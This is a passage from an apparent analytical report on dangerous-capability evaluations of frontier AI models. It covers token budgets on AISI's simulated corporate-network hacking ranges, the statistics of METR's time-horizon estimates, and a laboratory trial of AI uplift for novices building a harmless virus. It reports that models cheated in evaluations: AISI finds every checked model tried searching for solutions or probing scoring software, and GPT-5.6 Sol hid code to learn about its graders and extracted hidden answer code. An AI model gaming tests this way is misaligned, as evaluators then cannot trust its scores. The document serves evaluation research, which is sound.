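AISI also reports that the tokens a task needs grow with the time it takes a human, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, which leads to a very different estimate. If this relationship held, ten times as many tokens would be enough for tasks 10 to 27 times as long, or 140 to 375 hours. The measured horizon grew much more slowly between 2.5 and 50 million tokens, presumably because a model with enough tokens for a long task may still not complete it four times out of five. Nobody knows which relationship would dominate at 500 million tokens.

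There are reasons to expect the curve to flatten. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, where Barnett and Thiergart work, finds that performance levels off past some number of tokens for models from every release period, although that number grows over time. METR draws the curves for AI agents as flattening more than those for people, and considers this accurate for most tasks today. But AISI cites a test by Epoch AI in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software from scratch, a job that would have taken a human engineer weeks, and made progress that earlier models could not. So a budget of 500 million tokens is not absurd, at least for some tasks.

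Shorter runs might eventually replace some of this guesswork. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using twenty runs cut off at 1 million tokens each, whereas the full evaluation needs five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. But they found it hard to predict which previously unsolved tasks a new model would solve, and those tasks matter most for a worst-case ceiling.

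### A simulated company network

AISI's cyber ranges come closer to a real attack than isolated tasks do. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The models tested at the larger budgets kept making progress between 10 and 100 million tokens. According to AISI, no model finished the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million tokens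 would have recorded no completions, and someone might have concluded that none of the models could take over such a network.

AISI expected Mythos Preview to keep improving past 100 million tokens, but a later analysis by McFadyen and colleagues found that a newer version had levelled off by the token limit. Of the other four models they studied on the range, three were still improving at the limit and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off. They think Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while the newer Mythos Preview had probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps. That version finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and AISI reports that it also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10.

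By August the ability had spread to Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had planned to publish the model's weights in late July. In a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts within 100 million tokens (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). At that rate a single attempt would probably fail, but an attacker who can keep trying would probably succeed. The best closed models finished it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

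Other features of the range make it easier than a real target. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The builders also put in a path that leads to the goal. For these reasons, AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Defenders could also keep an attacker from using the whole token budget. Spending 100 million tokens exploring a live network gives them more chances to notice the attacker, who might have to stop long before the money runs out. An attacker exploring a private copy of the target's software wouldn't face that risk.

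Cheating can also inflate a model's score. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked for cheating tried it in some cyber tests, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or probing the scoring software. Staff read the transcripts by hand before AISI publishes capability results, and to the best of their knowledge the published figures include no successful cheating.

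### What an attempt costs

These budgets look small in dollars. In the March tests, AISI paid about $10 for an average run with a limit of 50 million tokens and less than $60 for the most expensive one. Most of Irregular's runs cost from under $1 to $20, and a few hard challenges approached $100. A run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. For open-weight models, AISI estimates the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far through The Last Ones as Sonnet 4.5.

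The table uses the $85 price to convert each budget into dollars. Actual prices vary by model, and a run that succeeds early costs less.

| Tokens per attempt | Approximate cost | What AISI found |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | $2 | Frontier 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours |
| 10 million | $9 | About 8% of narrow tasks still unsolved that models solve with more tokens |
| 30 million | $26 | Smallest budget at which any model finished The Last Ones |
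| 50 million | $43 | Frontier 80% time horizon of roughly 14 hours |
| 100 million | $85 | Best models finish The Last Ones in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts |

The standard cap of 2.5 million tokens represents an attacker who stops after spending about $2 on a task. OpenAI's simulated attacker for gpt-oss had a seven-figure budget. One million dollars would pay for more than 11,000 attempts on The Last Ones at $85 each, or for far longer attempts than AISI has tried.

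An evaluator spends more than an attacker making a single attempt, because the evaluator has to run many tasks several times each. Five runs on each of 71 tasks, at $10 per run, cost about $3,550 per model. A token budget ten times larger might cost ten times as much, which a government could pay for one model but might not want to pay for every new release.

Irregular has proposed deciding where to stop raising the budget by looking at cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $85 and one in ten works, each success costs $850. Cost per success is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra money goes into runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the lowest point. That makes sense for estimating what an economical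 attacker would do, but it seems too low for a worst-case ceiling, because someone who wants to break into one particular target may pay many times the lowest cost per success.

### Where more tokens stop helping

The hacking results do not hold in every subject. McFadyen and colleagues also ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions graded against criteria written by physicians, all six models' scores levelled off within the benchmark's usual budget of about 16,000 tokens. Raising the limit to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, raising the limit from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about 12 points.

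AISI reports that performance on two programming benchmarks rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens. But some published tests of these benchmarks already allow 7 million tokens or more, and McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget beyond the largest used in those tests added only 0.3 points on one benchmark and 1.3 on the other.

AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when the agent can check its own work. A model that writes an exploit can run it, see that it fails and try something else, while a model that answers a medical question gets no such feedback. If so, a model that advises on laboratory work should gain less from a large token budget than one that hacks, because the experiment happens elsewhere and takes days. AISI did not test this on biological weapons tasks, so this prediction is a guess.

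Even the HealthBench result has an exception. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget over ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the share of good answers rose from 50% to 78%, so the models could produce better answers than they usually gave. An attacker benefits only if they can recognise the best answer, the same condition that limited what majority voting could show in OpenAI's gpt-oss study. On the mathematics and programming benchmarks, splitting the budget raised scores by only 3 to 6 points. Newer models tended to gain less from splitting on all five benchmarks.

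### Which attacker does a budget represent?

In July 2025, a year before the large-budget results, AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* listed three ways in which malicious actors differ: their technical ability to apply elicitation methods, their expertise in writing prompts and judging the answers, and their computing resources. An evaluator can approximate different actors by varying the elicitation effort, from a plain prompt with a small budget for an amateur to expert prompts, good tools and a large budget for a well-equipped group.

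McFadyen and colleagues apply the idea to token budgets. The low end of the curve shows what people with few resources could do, and the high end shows the same for well-resourced actors. This is more useful than a single score because one experiment provides a ceiling for each level of spending. A reader who thinks AISI has assumed the wrong budget for an attacker can look at a different point on the curve.

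But the budget covers only one of the three differences. McFadyen and colleagues used the same simple scaffold at every budget, so they call their results a conservative lower bound. The result at 100 million tokens therefore describes an attacker who has money to spend but never improves their tools, and a state agency is unlikely to behave that way. In other respects, AISI gives the models better conditions than most attackers would have. In one evaluation in July 2026, AISI switched off the developers' cyber filters and gave the models internet access, to match what a capable human attacker could do.

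An attacker without access to the best model could also make up part of the difference by using more tokens. MIRI estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 times as much computation when it runs to reach the same performance. Extra tokens make up less of the difference on long, difficult tasks, where larger models gain more from each token.

### The minimum informative budget

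AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets. It plans to define them by checking whether a larger token budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. If it doesn't, the evaluator no longer needs to guess how much an attacker would spend, because spending more would not help.

A few thousand tokens might be enough for HealthBench, but by McFadyen and colleagues' measure even 50 million were too few for the narrow cyber tasks, since all ten models were still improving. The budget needed will also change with each generation, because newer models can use extra tokens that didn't help older ones. A levelled-off curve shows only that more tokens do not help with the scaffold tested, since a time limit or a poor way of condensing the history can flatten a curve as well as a lack of ability.

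McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds in at least two independent attempts, which excludes one-off lucky successes. This is sensible for measuring progress, but an attacker who can try a hundred times could benefit from a single lucky success. A worst-case measure would therefore have to include these successes, and would need many more runs to find them.

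Readers of published scores often can't tell what token limit was used. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report results on the benchmarks used in their study, including developers' model documentation and public leaderboards, and found no stated token limit in 42 of them.

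## METR's time horizons when few tasks are long enough

A test can find a model's limit only if it includes tasks that the model fails, however many tokens the evaluator pays for. METR introduced the time horizon, the measure that AISI also uses, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), when the best models had horizons of under two hours. In 2026, few tasks in METR's suite were too hard for the newest models, and METR was calling its highest estimates unreliable.

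### From human times to a horizon

METR first establishes how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the task, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher usually estimates the time instead. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The model then attempts each task, typically six to eight times.

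METR fits a curve to the results. The chance p that a model completes a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t, and METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model's 50% horizon, h, is four hours and the slope, β, is 1. The model should then complete 80% of its attempts at one-hour tasks, 50% at four-hour tasks and 20% at sixteen-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour. If β were 0.5 and h were still four hours, the 80% horizon would be only 15 minutes.

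METR calculates the interval around its estimate by resampling its data. It draws families of similar tasks at random, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons forms the interval. METR starts with whole families because a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so their results aren't independent.

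### Five tasks at the top

The Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which METR (2026) released in January, has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous version. METR had human timings for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Only five tasks in the suite take sixteen hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on reporting by The Decoder.

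As a simplified case, suppose a model tries five sixteen-hour tasks once each, these results are the only evidence about its horizon h, and β is 1. The best estimate of h is the value at which the curve matches the observed success rate at sixteen hours.

| Sixteen-hour tasks completed | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 11 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 24 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 64 hours |
| 5 of 5 | No finite estimate |

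One more success raises the estimate from 24 hours to 64. After five successes, a longer horizon always fits better than a shorter one, so the estimate has no limit. This is the reverse of the earlier calculation, in which a run of failures put an upper bound on a success rate. Five successes still support a lower bound of about 19 hours at 95% confidence, but no upper bound. In METR's actual fit, failures on shorter tasks usually keep the estimate finite, though those tasks are much shorter than the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

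Adding long tasks to the suite reduces the uncertainty. The upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate with the older suite and 2.3 times with the newer one. The uncertainty grew again with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, because it solved some of the hardest tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives its horizon as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the expanded suite as "now nearly saturated".

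In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish AISI's simulated company network. METR reported its horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. "At least" meant that the estimate was at the upper end of what the suite could measure. METR had not ruled out a shorter horizon, since the interval starts well below 16 hours. The results page, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has since carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

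### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

A month later, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold.

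| How METR scores a cheating attempt | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, so it was not a neutral choice. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

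A worst-case evaluator has reason to be wary of the usual rule of counting a cheating attempt as a failure, because the model might also have been able to do the task properly. Counting the attempt as a success assumes that it could have, which is no better supported. Getting at hidden files is a skill an intruder would want, but it doesn't show that the model can complete 270 hours of software work.

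METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The trend is a fair guide to what an ordinary new model can do, but it can't reveal a model that has jumped ahead of it, which is the case a worst-case evaluator most needs to catch. Much of the reassurance therefore depends on the benchmark scores.

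### The March 2026 correction

The estimates are also sensitive to how METR fits the curve. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting software, which it explained in a technical note later that month (METR, 2026). When searching for the most likely h and β, the software had subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of β, so it favoured shallow curves. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularization, to keep a model from fitting noise, but METR had no good reason to push the slope towards zero. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

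The slope matters so much because a strong model has many results on short tasks and few on long ones. Suppose the short tasks fix the curve at 80% success for one-hour tasks. With a slope of 1, the curve reaches 50% at four hours. With a slope of 0.8, it reaches 50% at about 5.7 hours, even though the model has not completed any more long tasks.

In another check, METR altered Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, so removing them made it fall more steeply and cross 50% at a shorter task length. The 12-hour estimate therefore depended partly on the model's failures on tasks that take people a few minutes.

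METR tried several other reasonable curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks it had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to just over seven hours, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. Most of these changes lowered the estimate but kept it within the published interval. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

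### Errors in the human times

The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest probably include some whose lengths were overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

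In a later analysis on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found an error in the other direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a worst-case ceiling depends on the length of the horizon, not just how fast it grows.

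METR's curve also assumes that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with a more flexible curve on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks of about 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumes. So increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends checking the assumption again as test suites add longer tasks, because it may not hold for them.

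### Longer tasks in November

METR has since added longer tasks. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as far longer than the original ones by METR's estimate, and some as more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

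These figures are second-hand, but if the doubling time is right, a suite with tasks ten times as long would stay useful for only about a year longer. Timing people on such tasks is also expensive. One attempt at a 100-hour task takes a skilled professional two and a half weeks, and METR needs several attempts to get a reliable average. For the tasks that matter most at the upper end of the time-horizon range, METR will probably have to keep estimating lengths rather than measuring them.

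The models did worse on the new tests that call for judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model may therefore score near the top of the scale on software tasks that a program can check and still fail at other parts of AI research.

### Which number to use

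The point estimate is too low to serve as a worst-case ceiling. The upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than five times the estimate, and an evaluator has no reason to assume that the true value is in the lower part of the interval.

Using the upper limit of the interval as the ceiling can give a figure that is implausibly high for one model and too low for another. METR wrote in its March note that no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so limits of 55 or 66 hours come from the assumed shape of the curve, and 11,400 hours is far from any observation. The interval also leaves out errors that resampling can't detect, such as a systematic error in the human times or a token budget that is too small (AISI's best horizon rose sevenfold with a larger budget).

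The lower limit is easier to defend. METR's data support the claim that Mythos Preview succeeds about half the time on software tasks of around 8.5 hours, though the human times may contain errors. If the evaluator has to show that a model is below some higher level, the suite may not be able to settle it, and the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even an exact 50% horizon would understate what an adversary can do if they can keep trying and accept a 10% success rate. By METR's formula, the horizon at success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. In the earlier example, with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 1, the 10% horizon is 36 hours. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6, which would put its 10% horizon at around 500 hours. The longest task is 30 hours or less, so that estimate is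 too far beyond the data to take seriously.

Retrying may also help less than the formula implies. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Retrying would help only with the remaining third, where the outcome varied.

### Horizons and danger

In January, METR (2026) published a note by one of the original paper's main authors, who thinks many people overstate the precision of the time horizon measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work unsupervised for 12 hours. The human times are for someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced colleague might need much less time. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so a horizon measured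 on software is weak evidence of how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

*The latest AI scaling graph* (Marcus, 2025) goes further and objects to using human time as the measure of difficulty at all. Fithian's results partly support this objection, since human time was a poor guide to difficulty for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, but a much better one for longer tasks. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) argues that the human sample was small and biased and that the tasks are unrealistic, since few penalize mistakes and none involves other agents who might compete with the model. As with AISI's simulated network, these omissions suggest that the results overstate what a model could do against a defended target.

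Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's benchmark with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, models handled tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from the benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The gap is a serious objection to using horizons to predict how soon AI will automate AI research, because the data come from that kind of work. It is weaker evidence about misuse, because employees bring a model whatever their jobs require, while an attacker can choose the tasks that models do best and discard the failures.

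## A laboratory trial with 153 novices and what it can bound

A time horizon measured on software is a poor guide to biology, where a person has to do much of the work by hand. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss covered biology only through written tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of how much language models helped novices. Most of the team work at Active Site, a non-profit that studies what AI can do in synthetic biology. The team describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind.

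### How the trial worked

The 153 participants came from the Boston area and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Each had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to two groups. The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, videos and textbooks, and read forums but not post on them. The 77 people in the AI group had all of this plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

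The tasks used harmless materials to model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that causes no disease. The other two were handling small volumes of liquid accurately and measuring a quantity of RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, worked alone, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

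The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group managed it, and five in the internet group.

| Task | Internet group | AI group | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
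| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. But the AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the results, they combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated the uplift on a typical task of this kind at about 1.4 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

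### Why "no significant difference" is not an upper bound

A significance test measures how surprising the results would be if the models made no difference. These results would be unsurprising either then or if the models helped a fair amount. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 (17%) to reach significance on the test Hong and colleagues used.

The researchers had planned for completion rates of 19% with the internet and 40% with AI, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The actual rates were much lower. At the rate seen in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

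*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that uplift studies should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because missing a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. Under the usual approximation for a one-sided test, detecting a doubling from 6.6% with that reliability would take around 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as the trial had in each group.

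An upper bound on the completion rate has to come from a confidence interval. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people succeeded, which gives an exact 95% interval of 1.4% to 12.8%. If the true rate were 12.8%, a group of this size would produce four or fewer completions only 2.5% of the time. (The same logic gives the 3/n bound when no one succeeds.) In the internet group, 5 of 76 people succeeded, which gives an interval of 2.2% to 14.7%.

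For uplift, the comparison between the groups matters more than either group's completion rate. The data are compatible with AI making completion 2.6 times as likely, and with a gain of up to 6.9 percentage points, or about 69 extra completions per thousand similar novices. The trial does make very large effects unlikely. A 40% completion rate is far outside the AI group's interval. The 6.9-point upper limit is also far below 15 points, which one of the trial's senior authors, in a post for METR (2026), gives as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find.

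The model's interval for a typical task also ends at 2.62, but that is a coincidence, and the two figures bound different things. The figure for a typical task depends on assuming that the tasks are similar, so that results from one can narrow the estimate for another. Taken alone, the data on producing a virus are consistent with a ratio as high as 3.3, and the data on measuring RNA with a ratio as high as 4.4.

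A bound for one task also doesn't apply to a whole project. If a project needed three independent tasks and AI made each 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of 2.9. For the trial's core sequence of tasks, the model's estimate is lower, at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, presumably because the AI group did no better at assembling DNA.

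### The average novice and the rare attacker

These figures are all averages over people who answered advertisements for a paid study. A worst-case ceiling concerns the few people who would use a model most effectively, and a group of 77 may not include any of them.

Suppose one novice in a thousand has the aptitude and persistence of a serious attacker. The chance that a group of 77 includes at least one is 1 − 0.999^77, or about 7%. A group would need roughly 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of including one. Even then, one person's success would hardly change the group's average, and nobody could tell from that one success whether AI had made the difference. One in a thousand is an invented figure, but the same problem arises for any trait that is rare in the group and common among attackers.

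An average can also hide uplift that is concentrated in a few people. If AI took one novice in a hundred from certain failure to certain success and did nothing for the rest, the completion rate would rise by one percentage point, which no trial of this size could detect. There would be a 46% chance that the group of 77 included no such person. Yet among 10,000 people who tried to misuse the model, about a hundred would become newly capable.

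AI could also help the most able people less than average, because someone who would succeed with a search engine and enough patience has little left to gain. Hong and colleagues looked for such differences in the cell task, the only core task with enough successes to analyse. Participants with higher scores on a reasoning test did better in general, and there was no sign that AI helped them more or less than it helped others. But the interval for the difference ran from less than half the effect to more than double, so the question remains open.

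Some participants in the AI group hardly used the models, while the heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. That is less than the 2.5 million AISI allows for a single hacking task under its low cap, though the two counts may not be directly comparable. Heavy users did not do clearly better. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The trial therefore measured what a model adds for people who are still learning to use it, and Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk. Wallace and colleagues instead tried to measure what a model could do when experts use it.

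### Time, motivation, teams and newer models

Each participant had 156 hours and could not study at home, whereas an attacker could take a year. The AI group grew its cells about six days sooner on average and tended to get further in the other tasks before time ran out. With a longer deadline, it might have completed some of those tasks. The internet group would also have had more time, so the effect of a longer deadline on uplift is less certain than its effect on the completion rate.

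Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing the protocol, which is a weaker motive than an attacker would have. Twenty-five dropped out or missed too many sessions, and Hong and colleagues counted them as failures. Among the 128 who kept coming, 80% of the AI group grew cells successfully, against 63% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because people may have left for reasons related to their group. But a worst-case evaluator cares about persistent people, and the estimate was slightly higher for them. There was still no sign that AI helped with the whole core sequence.

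The organisers blocked email and messaging so that everyone worked alone, but attackers can divide the work. Suppose five people from the AI group form a team that succeeds if at least one member completes each core task. If their results were independent and followed the rates in the table, the team would have about a 36% chance of success, against 5% for one person. A team of five from the internet group would have about a 29% chance. In this example, teamwork raises the completion rate much more than it raises the uplift from AI, so teamwork matters more to an evaluator estimating how many groups could do the work than to one only comparing models.

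The models have also changed. Those used in the trial often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents in the DNA task, and the AI group requested the right materials no more often than the internet group did. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology tools have since made fewer such errors. If general models have improved in the same way, they would now help most at the step where the AI group gained nothing. METR counts four new frontier models that came out while the trial was running, and proposes a new trial about every six months to check whether the quicker written tests are still a good guide in between. The proposal suits closed models, because a developer can strengthen their safeguards after a bad result, but it does not suit open-weight models.

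### Help that an attacker would not have

In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt would be. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with the reagents in stock. They received the target sequences and ready-made pieces of DNA, and could send samples for sequencing and get the results within a day. Hong and colleagues also simplified some steps, especially the DNA assembly, and let people start the virus task without completing the DNA task. The virus was easier to make than influenza. Participants didn't have to buy controlled materials, set up a laboratory, hide from the police or turn a biological product into a weapon.

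For these reasons, the share of novices who could carry out a real attack is probably far below 5%. The uplift in a real attack could be higher or lower than the trial measured, because leaving out a stage removes both its difficulty and any help that AI might have given with it. For example, if models are good at explaining how to equip a laboratory, the trial could not have shown it. An evaluator can reasonably treat the completion rate as a generous estimate for a lone novice with eight weeks, but has no similar reason to treat the measured uplift as generous.

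### Trials of written plans

Evaluators can cover more of an attack by asking people to plan it on paper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, published in July 2026, describes such a study. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues ran it, most of them while at Amazon and the others at Nemesys Insights. Their participants had a little scientific training, in most subjects at least one college course but no completed degree. Each received a scenario for an attack meant to cause at least a hundred casualties and wrote a plan for it, from obtaining materials to carrying it out. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the language model.

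One group planned with only public tools, and another had the model from the start. A third planned without the model and revised the plan with it the next day, so the researchers could separate help with creating a plan from help with improving one. Some of the model-assisted plans were rated as highly as an expert's instructions, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

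To count as material, uplift had to be both statistically significant and large enough to matter. This protects against false alarms, but it also makes a study with too few people more likely to find no material uplift even when the model provides it. In an earlier study that Gupta and colleagues describe, RAND assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without a language model and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. That result is weak evidence that language models provide no uplift, because the study had only 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023.

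Studies without laboratory work can also find a much larger benefit from AI than the laboratory trial did. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested two sets of novices, 10 from outside science and engineering and 47 with a technical background, on written questions and computer tasks. With AI they were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The laboratory trial suggests that models help much more with answering questions about a procedure than with carrying it out. No laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet.

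### Experts as participants and as a yardstick

Results from novices are little guide to what a trained biologist or a state programme could do. Some developers have separate thresholds for novices and for well-resourced actors, and a trial like this one is relevant only to the novice threshold. Evaluators could run a similar trial with experts, but it would probably be much harder, according to METR's post. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, the research needs stricter oversight, and when the goal is something new, there is no established protocol to score their work against. Gupta and colleagues say that OpenAI and Anthropic have used expert testers, but that those assessments relied on qualitative judgement, without control groups or statistical thresholds fixed in advance.

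A cheaper method is to compare a model with human experts on written tests, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Until recently, developers could cite scores below the experts' as evidence against serious danger, but they can no longer do so for most such tests. METR reports that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The AI group in the trial had o3 and still completed no more core sequences than the internet group, so outperforming experts on written tests does not establish that a model gives novices a large uplift.

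Hong and colleagues suggest a reason for the gap. Experts write the test questions in technical language, and they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, which novices often can't do. If this explanation is right, the same model could help a trained attacker more than the trial suggests, and a written test might be a better guide to the most that attacker could do.

The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, so cost does not fully explain why evaluators rely on written tests. According to METR's post, the main constraint is skilled staff, since the trial occupied four people for more than a year.

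### Asking people to estimate the rest

No trial can measure how many people would try to build a biological weapon, or how many of them would have the necessary skill. For such questions, risk modellers often use structured expert judgement, in which they collect probability estimates from many people by a fixed procedure and combine them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of a workshop, lists three possible sources of estimates: subject specialists, superforecasters (people with a record of good forecasting), and language models that simulate experts. It leaves open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a model's abilities help with a given step of a cyberattack. Some participants worried that little evidence supports using simulated experts, though there was strong interest in testing the idea.

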